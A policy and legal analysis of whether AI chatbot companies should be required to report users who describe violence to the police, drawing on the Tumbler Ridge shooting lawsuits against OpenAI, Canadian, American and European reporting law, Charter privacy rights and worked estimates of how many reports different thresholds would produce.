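Suppose a user spends four evenings describing shootings to a chatbot. The user names no victim or place, gives no date and doesn't mention owning a gun. Software flags the conversations and two reviewers read them. Both find them disturbing. They think there is a real chance that the user will shoot somebody one day, but neither would call it likely. (The banned account of June 2025 may have looked something like this to OpenAI's reviewers, though the real messages could have contained more.)

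*Smith v. Jones* gives the clearest answer. The company may not break confidentiality to report this threat, because nobody can say who is in danger and nothing suggests that the danger is imminent.

*Tarasoff* is harder to apply because the duty is to protect a foreseeable victim, and here the company has nobody to warn. Poddar didn't name Tarasoff either, but anyone who knew him could have worked out whom he meant. The missing date doesn't matter, and a jury might well think that "a real chance" of a shooting is a serious danger. Without a foreseeable victim, though, the company would probably win even if a court treated it like a therapist.

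Article 18 does not require a specific victim or date. The company narrowly avoids having to report because its reviewers doubted that the user was likely to shoot someone. If one reviewer decided that the user probably would, the company would have to report promptly, even if the evidence was weak. A company worried about penalties might report despite its reviewers' doubts and say that it had a suspicion.

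The exception in the American rule lets reviewers call the police only if they sincerely believe there is an emergency, though they don't need to know who the victim would be. Two companies could therefore read the same messages and make opposite decisions about calling the police without either breaking the law.

The Canadian Act doesn't cover violence, but Parliament could copy its wording into a law that did. An AI company would then have to report a user only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the user had already committed an offence on its service. Describing a shooting is probably not an offence in itself, so the company would not have to report it, however frightening it was.

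So none of the five wordings clearly requires a report. OpenAI no longer requires a target, means or timing and would now refer the June 2025 account, so its voluntary test may be broader than any of these laws. A government that wants at least the same result from every company can't get it by copying one of the five wordings.

The answers change if the user says the shootings take place at a particular high school. The students and staff are then an identifiable group, as the prostitutes of one neighbourhood were in *Smith v. Jones*, and under *Tarasoff* there is somebody to protect. If the user also gives a date three months away, the case for a report under Article 18 is stronger, because someone who has picked a date seems more likely to act. The same date weakens the case under the American rule, because three months leaves time to wait.

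### How narrow the duty should be

Two weeks after the shooting, Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, argued for a narrow duty to report. In Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), she said that making companies report every suspicion was "just not workable". The police couldn't handle so many reports, and companies would report a lot of behaviour that wasn't a problem. In 2021, Ottawa considered a requirement to report to the police as part of its online safety plans, but did not act on it after significant pushback.

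Laidlaw also expected that a legal minimum would not differ much from the policy OpenAI said it had. If she is right, a law in force in June 2025 might not have changed the company's decision. But a law in the same words would bind companies that have no policy, and it would let a regulator or court check whether a company had applied the words properly. That matters if senior people overruled the reviewers, as the lawsuits allege. Eby said in paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) that a clear threshold also protects companies from privacy complaints, because "They're just following the law". A law that permitted reporting and gave immunity for it would protect them from those complaints too, but it would leave them free not to report.

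Laidlaw doesn't want the duty to cover only imminent threats, however. She said the police should investigate if a company has real concerns about people's safety, "even if it's not imminent". Her narrow duty would therefore need another limit, such as how serious the harm must be or how certain the company must be.

The delays in the known cases are a good reason to think "imminent" is too strict. Poddar killed Tarasoff almost ten weeks after he told his psychologist, and Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban. A test that covered only the next week would probably have missed both. The argument is stronger for companies that ban dangerous users. A therapist who thinks a danger is real but distant can usually see the patient again next week, but a company that closes the account can't normally observe the user any longer. A threat that isn't imminent on the day of the ban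 may therefore never become reportable.

The main defence of requiring imminence is that reviewers can check the messages for signs of it, such as a planned date or a gun bought yesterday. Without that requirement, they have to predict what a stranger will do over an unlimited period, and the psychiatrists in *Tarasoff* said that even they could not predict violence reliably. A distant danger also leaves time for gentler measures, such as a helpline or an alert to a parent. I find this defence persuasive for most users, but less so for someone the company is about to ban, because it will have few chances to try anything else after the ban.

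A drafter could also keep the word "imminent" and rely on courts to read it broadly. In *Smith v. Jones*, the appeal court suspended its order so that the man could appeal again. The Supreme Court heard the case in October 1998, ruled in March 1999 and still called the danger imminent, so the judges can hardly have meant "within days". But a reviewer of flagged chats is unlikely to know this and will probably give the word its everyday meaning.

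It would be safer for the law to state explicitly what it requires. It could, for example, require that the threat be imminent while an account stays open, and drop that requirement when a company closes the account over violence. Reviewers would then have to decide whether they had reasonable grounds to believe that the user was likely to kill or badly injure someone at any time. This would not cover the user in the worked case, whom neither reviewer thought likely to act. To cover that user, the law would have to set a lower threshold of likelihood, and companies would then report many more people who were never going to hurt anyone.

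### Chatbot bills in the United States

American legislators have mostly focused on other remedies. *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026), written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, sorts the main requirements of state and federal chatbot bills into six groups, including transparency, age verification and data protection. Reporting users to the police is not a separate group, although a clause about it could fit under harm prevention.

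A California bill, the PAUSE Act, comes closer to the subject. It would require operators of companion chatbots to respond to "credible crisis expressions", statements that reasonably indicate an intent to harm oneself or others, according to a committee analysis published by the California State Assembly. No victim, date or plan is necessary, so the user in the worked case might well qualify. The bill can set such a low threshold because the consequences for the user are mild. The chatbot displays a warning, and if the crisis continues it stops responding for 20 minutes and shows the number of a crisis line, according to BillTrack50 (2026), which summarises what appears to be the same bill. From 2028, operators would also report these episodes to California's Office of Suicide Prevention once a year. An annual report may help officials see how often such conversations happen, but it comes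 too late to stop a particular attack. In mid-February the bill was waiting for a possible committee hearing in March.

Privacy advocates want the law to restrict disclosure to the police instead. The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model bill from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), would stop companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant. This would protect users whose chatbots may hold years of their private thoughts. But a warrant takes time, and the police can't ask for one about a user they have never heard of. A legislature that wanted both this protection and threat reports would need an exception for emergencies and a threshold for applying it. Canada's Bill C-34 would instead have services describe their referral practice in a public digital safety plan.

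### The lawsuits over OpenAI's failure to warn

Courts may decide before legislatures do whether AI companies have a duty to warn. The families' suits accuse OpenAI of negligence for not reporting Van Rootselaar's chats to the police, and of aiding and abetting her. The province has also sued the company, as Moon (2026) reported on 22 September in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

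OpenAI first tried to move the families' cases to British Columbia. It filed dozens of motions in September, arguing that the province's courts should hear them because the shooting involved its police, mental-health care, firearms rules and schools. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes one motion's claim that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. The location could affect the outcome because *Tarasoff* is a California decision, which a Canadian judge may consider but doesn't have to follow. The Supreme Court of Canada referred to it in *Smith v. Jones*, but still only allowed disclosure and didn't require it.

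OpenAI has also asked the federal court in California to dismiss the claims on their merits. It filed the motion weeks before an unredacted version became public on 7 December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The company denies having the "special duty to warn" that binds a psychotherapist when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person.

This defence addresses the weakest point in the comparison with *Tarasoff*. American common law does not usually require people to control someone else or warn others about them. The California court made an exception because a therapist and a patient have a special relationship, and it did not decide whether foreseeable harm could create a duty without one. Most American states now recognise some form of the therapist's duty, according to News Arena India, but that does not extend the duty to chatbot companies. OpenAI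 did not assess Van Rootselaar in person or agree to treat her. The plaintiffs can answer that it collected her private thoughts, had trained staff read some of them and could block her access.

If the plaintiffs get past that obstacle, the rest of *Tarasoff* may help them. The therapists in that case could not claim they had failed to foresee the violence, because according to the complaint they had predicted it and still hadn't warned the victim. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports a similar allegation that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police. OpenAI maintains that its reviewers found no credible and imminent planning.

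The plaintiffs also have an argument that doesn't require a special relationship. *Tarasoff* restates the ordinary rule that people owe a duty of care to anyone their conduct foreseeably endangers. If ChatGPT's replies helped Van Rootselaar prepare, the plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI's product added to the danger, so their claim would not depend only on the company's silence. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs have quoted the chats selectively and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times. It adds that her use fell by more than 90 percent after she complained about the newer version and said she would switch to another AI model. The refusals are some evidence that the safeguards often worked. They could also hurt the company on the duty to warn, because the plaintiffs may ask why so many refusals to one person did not lead to another human review. A court would then have to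 decide whether an automatic refusal counts as knowledge on the company's part.

A similar dispute in Florida concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The plaintiff, whose husband died in the attack, has replied that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect the company, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports. The argument that it could not have known is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff had read some of the messages and discussed calling the police.

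The documents that Bot Mutiny had reviewed by 7 December contained neither the plaintiffs' response to the newly public motion nor a hearing date. The judge had given the two sides a week to discuss how much of the complete chat logs to seal, and another week to file a joint request. Even a win for the families would not give companies a usable threshold. Companies would learn that failing to report can be expensive, but they would still have to guess what a jury might call reasonable, and would probably report more people than any of the five wordings requires.

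## Estimating how many reports a threshold will produce

Laidlaw's objection to a broad duty was partly that the police couldn't handle the volume. A government can check this before it passes a law, at least roughly, with four quantities. The *base rate* is the share of users who really are planning serious violence. *Sensitivity* is the share of those dangerous users that a test catches, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless users that it wrongly picks out. *Precision* is the share of the people picked out who are in fact dangerous. If $b$ is the base rate, $s$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

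$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,f}$$

The numerator is the share of all users who are dangerous and flagged by the test. The denominator adds the share who are harmless but flagged by mistake. When almost all users are harmless, the false flags can far outnumber the correct ones even if $f$ is very small.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are assumed. A chatbot company has 15 million users in Canada, and in a given year 15 of them are planning serious violence. Its software flags 90% of those 15 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. On average, it flags 13.5 dangerous users and about 15,000 harmless ones, so its precision, the share of flagged users who are dangerous, is about 0.09%.

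Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations, as they do at OpenAI. Suppose they refer 90% of the dangerous users and 5% of the harmless ones to the police. The police receive about 762 reports a year, of which 12 concern someone dangerous, a precision of 1.6%, or one report in 63. The company still misses about three of the 15 dangerous users.

Now suppose the law has a lower threshold, and reviewers pass on 98% of the dangerous users and 20% of the harmless ones. The police receive about 3,013 reports, and 0.4% of them are true. The lower threshold catches about one more dangerous user a year and adds 2,250 reports about harmless people. A legislator comparing the two thresholds should look at the extra reports, of which only about one in 2,100 is true. Preventing one massacre might justify a great many wasted visits, but each wasted visit exposes somebody's private conversations,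 a concern Laidlaw raised in *The push to regulate chatbots after Tumbler Ridge is raising privacy fears* (Osman, 2026).

### How far the answer depends on the assumptions

Nobody knows how many Canadian chatbot users are planning violence, and the estimate of 15 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The table starts from the case with the stricter reviewers and changes one assumption at a time.

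| Assumption changed | Reports a year | Dangerous users reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 762 | 12 | 1.6% |
| No human review | 15,014 | 13.5 | 0.09% |
| Looser reviewers | 3,013 | 13 | 0.4% |
| 150 dangerous users | 872 | 122 | 14% |
| Software catches 50% | 757 | 7 | 0.9% |
| Software wrongly flags 0.01% | 87 | 12 | 14% |
| A third of dangerous users leave | 758 | 8 | 1.1% |

The number of reports depends almost entirely on how often the software and the reviewers mistake harmless users for dangerous ones, and hardly at all on how many users are dangerous. A company can estimate that error rate from its own records. If nearly all flags are false, the false-positive rate is roughly the number of users flagged divided by the total number of users. A government can therefore forecast the load on the police fairly well without knowing how many users are dangerous, but it can't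 forecast the benefit the same way.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure because a company hardly ever learns which dangerous users its software missed. Even if a company knew that it had exactly 15 dangerous users and that its software had caught 13 of them, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

A false-positive rate also means little without a time period. In the example, the software wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless users over a whole year. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% every week, and each week's mistakes were independent, it would flag about 760,000 harmless people a year. The real figure would be lower, because the software would flag some of the same people repeatedly, such as horror writers.

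The 5% for reviewers may be optimistic. Reviewers see only the harmless users whose writing has already looked dangerous to software, and some of that writing will look dangerous to people as well.

However, OpenAI's actual numbers suggest that the example overstates the load. Its total for the third quarter of 2026 works out to roughly 800 referrals a year worldwide, and the stricter reviewers in the example make nearly that many from Canada alone. Unless Canadians are very unusual, OpenAI must refer a far smaller share of its harmless users than the example assumes. Its reviewers may be very good at telling dangerous users from harmless ones, or they may refer few people of either kind, but we can't tell which from the total.

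Applying a draft threshold to old cases would give a better forecast. The review that Solomon requested in March could serve as a model, since he wanted it to cover every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). If OpenAI published how many accounts it had flagged and how many met its new criteria, Parliament could replace two of the guesses with measured values. The exercise would not count dangerous users whom the software never flagged.

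### Whether a false positive is always wasted

The example counts a report as true only if the user was planning serious violence, which is too narrow a measure of how useful reports are to the police. The Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI may never have intended to kill his former girlfriend, but he was guilty of stalking her. Other reports will lead officers to people who need medical help. If one in ten of the 750 "false" reports revealed a crime or an emergency, about 87 of all 762 reports (11%) would be useful.

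This correction is fair, but it can also justify almost any threshold, because police who visit enough people will find some crimes, whatever the reason for the visits. A legislature that wants companies to report stalking should include stalking in the definition of the harm, and then estimate how many reports that definition will produce.

Users may also respond to the law. People planning violence have the most reason to move to a service that doesn't report, or to a model that runs on their own computer. If a third of them leave, the total number of reports falls only from 762 to 758, but the number about dangerous users falls from 12 to eight. Some harmless users might also leave, or stop confiding in a chatbot when they are in distress. This would reduce the number of reports slightly, but the estimate doesn't include any harm to these users.

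### Volumes under existing duties

Laws already require companies to report child exploitation and suspicious payments, which produces reports in bulk. Records of these reports help show how the wording of a legal duty affects the number of reports, and what share of them investigators can use. They can't show how precise reports about threats of violence would be, because a reviewer assessing a threat has to predict what someone will do, while a reviewer looking at an illegal image doesn't have to predict anything.

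The largest system is the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs in the United States. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports in 2025, and five companies made more than three quarters of the industry reports. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, extended the American reporting duty to the online enticement of children and child sex trafficking. In 2025, reports of enticement rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and reports of trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC attributes much of this to the new law, so adding a category to a reporting duty can more than double the reports in that category within a year or so. A single company can also shift the total. Amazon's AI services made more than 1.1 million reports about suspected abuse images in AI training data, and none contained information that could lead to an offender or a victim.

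Germany's experience with Article 18 of the Digital Services Act is almost the opposite. The federal government reported to parliament that the BKA received 1,789 direct reports under the article between October 2023 and December 2024 (Bundesregierung, 2025). Two German chat services and a hosting company filed 87% of them. The very large platforms and search engines, each with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, filed 95 reports. Over the same period, NCMEC passed on about 163,000 reports from these large companies, all about sexual violence against minors.

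So the large companies were clearly able to report. The government suggests that they may not be fully meeting the European duty, possibly because Article 18 doesn't list the crimes it covers and lets companies choose which channel to report through. American law names the crimes and has one place to send reports. A Canadian duty as vague as Article 18 might therefore produce a handful of reports rather than the hundreds estimated in the worked example.

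The BKA also runs a separate office for criminal content online, but few of the reports it receives are ones that companies had a duty to make. The government told the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, that this office received 36,015 reports between January 2024 and June 2025. heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025) says that trusted flaggers made 6,073 of the 6,241 reports in the second quarter of 2025. These are mostly hotlines and public bodies that pass on posts they consider illegal.

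In Canada, banks, casinos and other businesses must report suspicious transactions to FINTRAC, the federal financial intelligence agency. They filed 631,137 reports in 2023–24, about seven times as many as a decade earlier, according to the news outlet IJF. Some of the growth probably reflects more payments and more businesses under the duty. But one would also expect growth if businesses risk a penalty for failing to report and almost nothing for reporting too much. A chatbot company facing penalties would have the same incentive, which is a reason to take the looser reviewers in the example seriously.

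### What investigators did with the reports

NCMEC escalated about 53,000 of the CyberTipline's 21.3 million reports (one in 400) as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. Most of the others concerned material that is illegal in itself, so they weren't false positives. But the proportion gives some idea of how much sorting a large system needs before anyone can send an officer.

More than 10% of industry reports also lacked enough information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. NCMEC names 12 companies for which this was true of more than half their reports, including two chatbot makers, Character Technologies and xAI. xAI's reports improved significantly in early 2026, and OpenAI is not on the list. NCMEC classed 18.8 million reports as referrals, which usually include user details and a possible location, and 4.5 million as informational. The two figures add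 up to more than the year's total, so they don't give a reliable share of usable reports.

The BKA judged 71% of the 1,773 direct reports it received in 2024 to be relevant to the police. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.6% in the worked example, because a report counted as relevant if it appeared to involve a crime or a risk of suicide, even if nobody had shown that the user would go on to hurt someone. Most of the reports weren't about future violence. Over the whole fifteen months, the government classed 1,055 under sexual offences, 62 under offences against personal freedom, which in German law include threats, and seven under offences against life. The BKA could identify the responsible local police in only 64% of the 2024 cases, partly because the reports were poor.

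REspect! (2026), one of the German trusted flaggers, received 21,813 cases from the public in 2025 and forwarded the 4,677 (21%) it considered criminal to the BKA. That share is close to the 20% assumed for the looser reviewers, but the comparison is rough because REspect! staff were judging whether a post broke the law, and nobody knows how many of their decisions were wrong.

FINTRAC's *2024–25 Annual Report* describes a record 2,730 disclosures of intelligence to police and other agencies, and 96% of the feedback from Canadian agencies rated the intelligence as actionable. In October 2026, however, the federal auditor general found that FINTRAC took an average of 112 days to deliver intelligence after an agency raised a concern. Half of the recipients surveyed said that it came too late to be useful (Chouiekh, 2026, *Auditor general finds persistent weaknesses at Canada’s money laundering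 watchdog*). These findings are compatible because FINTRAC calls intelligence actionable even if it only corroborates what investigators already have, so late intelligence can still qualify.

Most of the 2,730 disclosures began with a request or information from the police, and FINTRAC searched the reports it already held. FINTRAC started only 622 without such a prompt. Those are the most relevant to threat reports, since the police usually won't have heard of a chatbot user either. In the auditor general's survey, 35% of respondents said that such intelligence led to new investigations most or all of the time. A bank's report can help to convict someone even after two years in a database. An international evaluation found that FINTRAC answered 40% of urgent cases within ten days and the rest within 30, but even ten days would be too slow for an imminent threat.

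### How much the police in Canada could take on

The RCMP had about 19,000 officers in September 2025 and needed at least 3,400 more, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *RCMP failed to recruit enough police officers to meet operational needs*. In nine of the 11 divisions where it does front-line policing, more than 7% of positions were vacant, a level the force considers critical. The vacancy rate was highest in the Northwest Territories, at 22.9%, and Nunavut, at 21.5%, compared with only 2.4% in British Columbia. The same national total of reports would therefore be much harder to handle in some places than in others.

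Specialist units are under pressure too. The RCMP's National Child Exploitation Crime Centre forwards suspected cases to local forces, and Statistics Canada's *Online child sexual exploitation* notes that many of those forces lack the resources to investigate every case. In New Brunswick, the files of the RCMP's internet child exploitation unit rose by 151% between 2019 and 2024. The unit has 15 members and is the second-largest of its kind in the RCMP, CTV News reported. In Kamloops, British Columbia, the RCMP received 100 child exploitation files in 2025, up from 62 the year before, according to CFJC Today's *Kamloops RCMP report disturbing increase in sexual assault, child exploitation files* (2026).

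When investigators are this scarce, police statistics are a poor guide to how much crime there is. Global News (2026) reported that Canadian police recorded 16,905 incidents of online child sexual exploitation in 2024, down 16% from 2023. Statistics Canada (2026) warns that the number of investigators may influence how many incidents the police record. A government that judged a threat-reporting duty by the number of investigations it led to would have the same problem.

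None of this evidence shows how many threat reports the police could handle, but a rough calculation can estimate how many officers they would need. Suppose each report takes two officers a full working day, and an officer works 1,600 hours a year. The 762 reports in the example would then occupy about eight full-time officers across the country, and the 3,013 reports about 30. If the company skipped human review and sent every flag, the police would need 150 officers. Reports from several companies would increase these numbers, and a credible threat could take weeks to investigate. Still, the hours alone don't seem to be a decisive objection to the two thresholds with human review. Laidlaw's warning applies much better to a law that makes companies report every suspicion.

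The more serious problem is probably keeping officers attentive. At a precision of 1.6%, an officer would typically visit dozens of harmless people before meeting one dangerous user, and would have to take that visit as seriously as the first. At 0.4%, the officer would visit more than 200. The reports would be easier to act on if companies ranked them by urgency and included the evidence for each, and if the police could compare them with what they already knew about the person.

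## Fitting a reporting duty within Canadian privacy law and the Charter

Canadian privacy law did not bar OpenAI from telling the police about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. The *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000) sets the federal rules for how businesses handle personal information. A company normally needs a person's consent to share that information, but section 7 lists many exceptions, and some fit a threat report well.

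### What a company may already tell the police

Under the emergency exception, a company may give information to the police, the intended victim, a hospital or anyone else who needs it because of "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual". The exception doesn't specify how certain the company must be, and section 7 doesn't define an emergency. A guide from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada gives examples such as floods, pandemics and terrorism, which are very different from one person typing threats to a chatbot.

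The company must also tell the user in writing, "without delay", that it has passed the information on, so a user who is planning a shooting could learn of the report before the police arrive.

Another exception has no such notice requirement. A company may go to a government institution on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to an offence that somebody has committed, is committing or is about to commit. This suits a user who announces that he will kill his supervisor on Friday. It doesn't suit a user who seems dangerous but has done nothing illegal and may not act for months. (Suspicion alone is enough if the information concerns national security, but few threats of violence would qualify.)

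These permissions are much older than any proposal for a duty to report threats. PIPEDA has had an emergency exception since 2000, and the text published by the Government of Canada (2004) already let companies use personal information to respond to such an emergency. OpenAI could therefore have called the RCMP if its staff had believed there was an emergency. The company says they found no credible and imminent planning, which would have made it awkward to rely on the exception. PIPEDA's permission thus depended on much the same judgment as OpenAI's own test.

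Parliament could create a duty to report without amending PIPEDA, because section 7 also allows any disclosure "required by law". But that exception doesn't require the company to notify the user. A company that reports a user today under the emergency exception must give them written notice. If a new law made the same report compulsory, the user would lose the right to that notice unless the law provided for it.

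### What Bill C-36 would change

Bill C-36, which Solomon introduced on 15 June 2026, would replace the privacy part of PIPEDA with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. The rules on disclosure to government institutions would stay the same, according to *Bill C-36* (2026), Department of Justice Canada's statement on how the bill fits with the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. A clause-by-clause comparison on the legal site Mondaq shows that the emergency exception would also remain, including its written notice requirement.

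The bill would, however, add an exception that might cover some users whose behaviour is worrying but not an emergency. A company could disclose information without consent for an activity in which it has a "legitimate interest", if that interest outweighs any foreseeable harm to the person and a reasonable person would expect the disclosure. It would first have to carry out a privacy impact assessment, take reasonable steps to reduce the harm, and keep a record that the regulator could demand to see. Preventing a killing is surely a legitimate interest, and OpenAI has announced that it refers users to the police, so users arguably expect it. But a police visit can seriously harm an innocent person, and a company would have to weigh that harm before it knew whether the person was innocent.

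Mistaken referrals could also become more expensive. The law firm Gowling WLG describes administrative penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and up to $25 million or 5% for certain offences. If a separate law penalised failure to report, a company unsure whether to report a case could face a large penalty either way. Drafters would need to state clearly that reporting under the duty does not breach the privacy law.

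Bill C-36 would also take private-sector privacy enforcement away from the federal Privacy Commissioner. Bill C-34's proposed Digital Safety Commission would become the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, and one of its members would investigate privacy complaints. On its campaign page *Fix Bill C-36*, OpenMedia objects that Cabinet would appoint the new body and that it would report to Solomon, who is also responsible for attracting AI investment. For threat reports, one body might supervise both the companies' safety measures and their respect for users' privacy. It could weigh the two together, but users who thought a company had reported them wrongly might doubt its neutrality.

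None of this is law yet. The parliamentary record for *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026) showed no second-reading debate over the summer. The bill was still pending when members returned in September (Rijo, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*).

### Section 8 of the Charter

Parliament can't amend the Charter the way it can amend a privacy statute. Section 8 of the Charter protects people against unreasonable search or seizure by the state wherever they can reasonably expect privacy. According to the Department of Justice Canada, a search is reasonable if a law authorises it, the law is reasonable, and officers carry out the search reasonably.

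In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), the Supreme Court of Canada applied section 8 to information held by an internet provider. Police in Saskatoon had the internet address of a computer that was sharing child sexual abuse images. They asked the provider for the name on the account without a warrant, and the provider gave it to them. The Court held that this request was a search, because the name would connect a person to things he had done online while anonymous. PIPEDA allowed the provider to disclose the name if the police had lawful authority to ask for it, but the Act didn't give the police that authority. The Court said police might not need a warrant in urgent cases, and it admitted the evidence because the police had reasonably believed they were acting lawfully.

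In *R. v. Bykovets* (2024), Calgary police investigating fraudulent online purchases asked a payment company for internet addresses without any names. The Court held by five votes to four that even this was a search, since an address can be the first step towards finding out who someone is and what that person does online. The majority also noted that companies can volunteer detailed records of a user's activity without the Charter applying to them.

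Chatbot conversations reveal far more than an internet address. If the police asked OpenAI for a user's messages without a warrant or an emergency, a court would almost certainly call the request a search. OpenAI's referrals are different because the company approaches the police. A legal duty would fall somewhere between the two, because the company would still make the first contact but would do so on the state's orders.

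Parliament is already considering making it easier for police to identify users. Parliament Audit's *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage* (2026) reports that the House passed Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, on 18 June and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let police compel a company to identify a subscriber on "reasonable grounds to suspect", which the site describes as a lower standard than the present one. It would give police the kind of legal authority they lacked in *Spencer*, though a court could still find the law unreasonable.

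### Whether a reporting company becomes an agent of the state

The constitutional argument against a duty begins with users' expectation of privacy. People tell chatbots things they might not tell a friend, and they don't expect the police to read what they write. OpenAI warns users that it may contact the police, but that warning hardly means users consent to the police reading everything. In *Spencer*, the internet provider's terms of service did not remove the customer's expectation of privacy.

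The argument's next premise is that section 8 can apply to a private company if it acts as an agent of the state. In *R. v. Buhay* (2003), security guards at a bus depot smelled cannabis, had a locker opened and called the police. The Supreme Court asked whether they would have searched the locker in the same way without police involvement. They would have, so they weren't state agents, and the Court said that general encouragement to help detect crime wouldn't usually make someone an agent. (The police still breached section 8 when they took the drugs from the locker without a warrant. A company's freedom to make a referral doesn't necessarily settle what officers may do with it.)

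A law that required companies to monitor users would go well beyond encouraging them to do so. A company that scanned every conversation to avoid penalties set by Parliament would be searching on the state's behalf. The critics conclude that the state would be searching millions of people without a warrant or any reason to suspect them. The government could defend such a law as reasonable, or as a justified limit on a Charter right, but that would be difficult because Canadian courts usually expect the state to have grounds for suspicion before it searches private communications.

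A reporting duty can avoid most of this if it applies only to what a company already knows. OpenAI scans conversations for its own reasons, and its staff reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account when no Canadian law required them to. They would have done so without the state's involvement, so under the test in *Buhay*, that part of the process would probably not count as a state search.

The argument that the company acted privately is stronger for its scanning of messages than for its report to the police. Without the law, the company might never have given the police the messages, so a court could treat a compulsory report as a seizure by the state even if the scanning was private. The government would then have to show that the duty was reasonable. It would have a good case if the law covered only grave and urgent threats, when there is no time to get a warrant, but a weaker one if the law also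 covered distant threats. A duty to report banned users whose threats aren't imminent would therefore need more protection for privacy, such as sending the police a short summary and requiring them to get a warrant for the conversations.

The duty must also be limited in practice to what a company already knows. If a company were liable for threats that it *should* have found, it would have to search for them, and the objection would fully apply again. Heavy penalties could also push companies to search, even if the statute said that they didn't have to. The incentives in Bill C-34 raise this question, among others.

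### Private chats and public posts

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to treating a chatbot as another social media service. Shortly after the shooting, some politicians looked to the Online Harms Act, or Bill C-63, which had lapsed in 2025. In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI*, Geist pointed out that the bill covered material that could spread rapidly to a large audience. Usually only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation, which Geist thinks is much more like a private message, an email or a search query than a public post.

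Bill C-63 excluded private messaging from its duties. It also said that companies didn't have to search proactively for harmful content, with a narrow exception for material that sexually victimises children. The Department of Justice relied on both limits when it explained why the bill was consistent with the Charter, so a government that dropped them to cover chatbots would lose part of that defence. Geist recalls that critics of the 2021 plans for police reporting feared that platforms would report too much and become agents of law enforcement.

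The comparison with email works for privacy but less well for the company's role. An email provider delivers a message to someone else, who can call the police if it is alarming, whereas a chatbot company's own model answers the user, and nobody else may ever see the threat. It would be odd for the company to have no responsibility after its staff had read the conversation. Geist argues that identifying dangerous users would almost inevitably require companies to monitor chats, and he is most persuasive about laws that would make them do so. OpenAI already monitors chats, so a duty to report what it already knows would not necessarily require more scanning.

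Geist would begin with a law requiring companies to fully disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. That would avoid most of the Charter problems and show users what might lead to a report. But a company could comply by publishing a policy of rarely calling the police.

### Whether reporting deters people from seeking help

A distressed person who expects a police visit may stop confiding in a chatbot. The best evidence on this comes from older reporting duties.

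In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that, at different times, adopted different laws on therapists' duty to warn. Edwards estimated that mandatory duties increased homicides by 5%. One possible explanation is that dangerous patients avoided treatment or told their therapists less. The estimate gives reason to doubt that more reporting must save lives, but states that adopted mandatory duties may have differed in other ways that affected homicide. It also doesn't show directly that patients avoided treatment.

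Lippy and colleagues (2020) surveyed survivors of domestic violence who had contacted an American hotline, and more than a third said that fear of a mandatory report had kept them from asking someone for help. Survivors might fear a report because it could anger an abuser or bring in child protection services. Someone having violent thoughts has different reasons to stay silent, but they are probably at least as strong.

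Both findings make deterrence plausible for chatbots, but the size of the effect could be very different. A patient who avoids a therapist loses treatment, while a user who avoids ChatGPT may lose something much less useful, or even harmful. A rule can also deter only users who know about it. OpenAI already makes referrals, and the Tumbler Ridge case has made the practice widely known, so some of the deterrence may have happened without a new law.

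A drafter could reduce the risk by limiting the duty to threats against other people. The law would then not require a company to tell the police about chatbot users who are thinking about killing themselves. The company could still call for help in an emergency, because PIPEDA's emergency exception is broad enough to include suicide.

### What the privacy commissioners have said

Canadian privacy regulators began investigating OpenAI before the shooting, but over different questions. The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta commissioners opened a joint investigation of ChatGPT in 2023, examined the models it ran on at the time, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and published their findings in May 2026. The federal commissioner's office said OpenAI had significantly limited the personal information it used to train new models. OpenAI also promised further changes and will report to the regulators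 every quarter until it has made them all, according to Bronskill and Karadeglija (2026), in *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*.

PIPEDA permits some reports about dangerous users but requires none, so it doesn't settle when OpenAI should call the police. It also gives the federal privacy commissioner little basis for faulting a company that stays silent.

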